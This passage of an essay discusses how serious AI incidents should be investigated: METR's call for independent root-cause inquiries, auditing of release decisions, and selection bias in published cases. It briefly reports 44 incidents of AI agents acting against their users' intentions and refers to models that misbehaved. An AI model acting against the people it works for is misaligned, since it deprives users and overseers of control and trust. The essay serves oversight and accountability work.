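METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations into the root causes of serious incidents, or at least to review such investigations in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal, which METR published on 28 July. Investigators would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests narrower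 first inquiries to establish basic facts quickly.

The August investigation was one of these narrower inquiries. The full version would go much further, but METR's questions mostly concern why a model misbehaved. Investigators also need to ask why people let the work continue. Aviation investigators often use a classification system that runs from the operator's mistake up through supervision to the organisation's decisions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites this system as a template for investigating AI incidents. A similar inquiry into the events of July 2026 would examine the restart as closely as the agents' messages, and would start from the first known sign in May.

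The three kinds of check work best together. Internal auditors can examine ordinary releases every month and report to the board. A standing evaluator can test whether those auditors are missing things, and will already know the systems when an incident happens. For a serious incident, the board committee or a regulator should appoint the inquiry and set the period it covers, because the executives whose decisions are in question have an interest in where that period begins. Anthropic released an internal review and METR's outside review together when it published its first sabotage risk report (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). A company could also publish internal and outside audits of its decisions together, so that readers could see where they disagreed.

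### Bias in the available cases

Most published cases are failures, since few people investigate a release that went well. This makes it hard to tell which habits cause trouble. Suppose ten of a company's 100 releases go badly, and the company announced the launch date before approval in nine of those ten and in 81 of the 90 that went well. The rate is 90% in both groups, so the early announcements don't explain the failures. Someone who studied only the ten failures might conclude that they do.

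OpenAI also accounts for a large share of what is publicly known. Musk's lawsuit put its executives under oath, reporters obtained its staff's emails, and the break-in at Hugging Face brought subpoenas and a long technical report. Other labs may make decisions better, or they may just have kept their files private. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder counts 44 incidents in it of agents acting against their users' intentions, so the problem of misbehaving agents is not limited to one company. Nobody has made a similar count of decisions made before they were reviewed.

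Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry reduce this bias by collecting reports of near misses as well as accidents. AI labs could also examine a random sample of uneventful decisions. If internal auditors at several labs reconstructed 20 ordinary releases each, using the same list of records, they could find out how often approval came after the decision when nothing went wrong. They would also learn what a normal file looks like, including its gaps, which would make it easier to recognise a file written after the decision.
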